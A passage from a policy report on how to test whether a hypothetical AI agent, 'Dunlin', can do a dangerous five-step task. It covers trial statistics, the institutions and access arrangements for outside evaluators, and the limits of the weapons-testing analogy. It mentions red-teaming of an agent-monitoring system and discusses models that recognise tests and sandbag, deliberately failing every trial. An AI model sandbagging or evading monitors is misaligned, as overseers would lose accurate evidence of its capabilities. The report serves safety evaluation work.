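These figures assume that tries are independent, but an agent with a memory can learn from its failures. A better design treats a campaign of 50 tries as a single trial and lets Dunlin keep its notes throughout. If 60 such campaigns all fail, the upper limit on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 4.9 percent, which narrowly supports the claim. This takes 3,000 tries, about as many as before, but only the campaigns have to be independent.

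Even that may not hold if testers run ten campaigns on each of six test networks. If each network's design decides whether Dunlin can succeed there, the 60 campaigns provide only as much evidence as six, and the upper limit is 39 percent. Testing on 60 different networks would be better than running more campaigns on the same six.

Spreading the trials over different versions of the agent also weakens the result. With ten campaigns for each of six scaffolds, the upper limit for any one scaffold is 26 percent. The 4.9 percent limit would apply only to the average across scaffolds, but a user would choose the best one.

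If one campaign succeeds, the developer can no longer say that Dunlin can't do the task. The developer could still defend the 5 percent limit, but only if testers ran 93 campaigns in total with no second success and the plan had allowed for that extension from the start. Whether to release an agent known to have done the task once is a separate decision.

A developer that can't run thousands of trials might instead limit the number of tries. If it closed a customer's account after three failures, the upper limit based on the original 60 trials would be 14 percent. Its argument would then depend on two safeguards that need separate testing: detecting the failures and stopping the customer from opening another account.

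### Who would run the test

The US government's nearest equivalent to a weapons test office is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small Commerce Department center that until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could politicize the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

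The center also can't rely on a legal duty to submit models for testing. A presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful models before release, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The testing framework is voluntary, and as of September the White House had not made it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

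Private evaluators have more experience with this kind of test but depend on developers for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. Poor access weakens an inability argument because the test is more likely to miss a capability that exists. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time, and argues that more access would reduce false negatives.

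Access improved in 2026. Charnock and colleagues describe two early cases in which evaluators worked inside a company. In March, one person from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

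In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they provided less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

Control over publication is still in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. Under the agreement for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could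 still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

The arrangement did leave room for disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Some secrecy would also be reasonable in the Dunlin test, since a full account of how skilled users got the best results could help someone repeat them.

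METR relies on donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

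The table compares these arrangements with the legal position of the Pentagon's operational test office.

| | Operational test office | Outside evaluators of AI in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Access | All records it considers necessary, by law | Whatever the developer agrees to |
| Test plan | Must approve it in writing before an initial operational test | Negotiated with the developer |
| Effect on release | Full-rate production waits for the test and report, with some exceptions | Usually none |
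| Reporting | Congress receives the report unchanged | The developer may be able to redact it |
| Money | The Pentagon must request enough from Congress | Donations or the developer |

Legal protection has limits and did not prevent the 2025 cuts to the test office. Still, a developer can end a contract with an evaluator far more easily than the Pentagon can repeal a law.

Some governments are starting to require outside review. Charnock and colleagues note that a European Union code of practice commits the companies that sign it to independent external evaluations of their models. An Illinois law requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 according to Kalkar and colleagues. They also describe a California law, passed in September 2026, that lets the state officially recognize qualified evaluators but doesn't require anyone to use them. A bill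 in Congress would require large developers to have an outside assessment every six months.

These measures would strengthen evaluators' position, but they may not lead to a test like Dunlin's. In the Illinois audit, an auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, and could do so without testing an assembled agent. Kalkar and colleagues also criticize current proposals for concentrating on models and catastrophic risks, and want evaluators to examine whole systems where people use them.

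The best available arrangement is probably for a public body with a legal right of access to set the rules and deliver the verdict, and to hire specialists such as METR to do the elicitation. Until such a body exists, a contract could give evaluators some of the same powers. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and that evaluators keep editorial control and report whether any redactions affect their conclusions.

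### Where the comparison with weapons is weakest

Agents change much faster than weapons. By the time testers finish 60 campaigns, customers may be using a new version of Dunlin. Testers can rerun automated trials after each update, but they can't repeat several weeks of work by skilled users every week.

Testers could build in a margin by giving Dunlin the solutions to two of the five steps and seeing whether it can finish the other three. If it still fails every campaign, a slightly better version next month is less likely to succeed without help. If it succeeds, the developer knows that the inability argument may soon stop holding.

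Testing also has to start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally. The Hugging Face incident, for example, happened much earlier in development. Dunlin should therefore be tested before the developer's own staff use it widely, and again before its release.

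Software trials are also far cheaper than missile shots, which seems to remove the main reason for relying on component tests. If a try costs $20 in computing, the 3,000 tries in 60 campaigns cost $60,000. But lower prices help attackers too. If the price halves, both sides can make twice as many tries, and testers still need about 58 for each one an attacker can make. Testers gain an advantage only if they have much more money than the attacker, or if failed tries get the attacker caught.

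The difference between testing for a minimum and testing for a maximum is harder to deal with. A weapons tester can try the configuration that troops will receive, but Dunlin's testers have to guess which configuration is strongest. Giving several independent teams the same budget and a prize for the first success would make a bad guess less likely. Teams using very different methods all stalling at the same step would be better evidence than one team's failure, though a method none of them thought of could still work.

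Capable models, unlike missiles, may also recognize a test and behave differently. Pistillo and Stix recommend testing models for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Running more trials would not solve this problem, because an agent that recognizes the test could deliberately fail all 3,000 tries, making the calculated upper limit meaningless.

Testers can make the network look like a real customer's and mix in harmless jobs that need the same five skills as the harmful task. If Dunlin does well on those jobs but fails the harmful task, they should suspect that it is holding back. They could also train a copy of Dunlin on practice versions of the task and see whether its score jumps. None of these checks is conclusive. An agent that underperformed on the harmless jobs too would not be caught by comparing the two scores, so the inability argument is weakest for the models most capable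 of recognizing a test.

Finally, users can build systems the developer has never seen. The Army decides which radio goes into a Lapwing truck, but a customer can connect Dunlin to a private database, a second company's model or a tool released last week. Kalkar and colleagues argue that verification should continue after deployment and draw on reports of incidents and real use. If Dunlin runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for new kinds of connections, block them and reopen the test. If customers can download the model, the developer can't see what they add or take the model back. The developer's claim then has to cover every scaffold anyone might build for as long as copies exist.
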